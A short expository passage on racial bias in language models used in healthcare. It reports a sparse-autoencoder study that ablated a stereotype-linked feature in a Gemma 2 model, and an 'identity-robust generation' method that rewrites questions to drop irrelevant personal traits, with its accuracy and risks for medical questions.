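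In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) show that useful and harmful associations can be closely linked. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features. In a small Gemma 2 model, one feature responded to the words "African American", to cocaine use and imprisonment, and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. Switching it off reduced the share of Black patients in invented stories about cocaine abuse from 88 to 46 per cent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 per cent. The method was less successful on realistic tasks using patients' notes. Switching off such a feature could weaken the medical associations along with the stereotypes.

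Identity-robust generation handles the objection most directly, because it decides separately for each question whether a trait matters. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8 per cent of 500 rewritten questions. In one of the errors, the software removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The reviewers checked questions about common misconceptions, where the asker's identity seldom matters. The right answer to a medical question depends more often on age or sex, and a mistake could do more harm. A medical service could reduce that risk by keeping any trait whose relevance is uncertain, though this would leave some bias in its answers.
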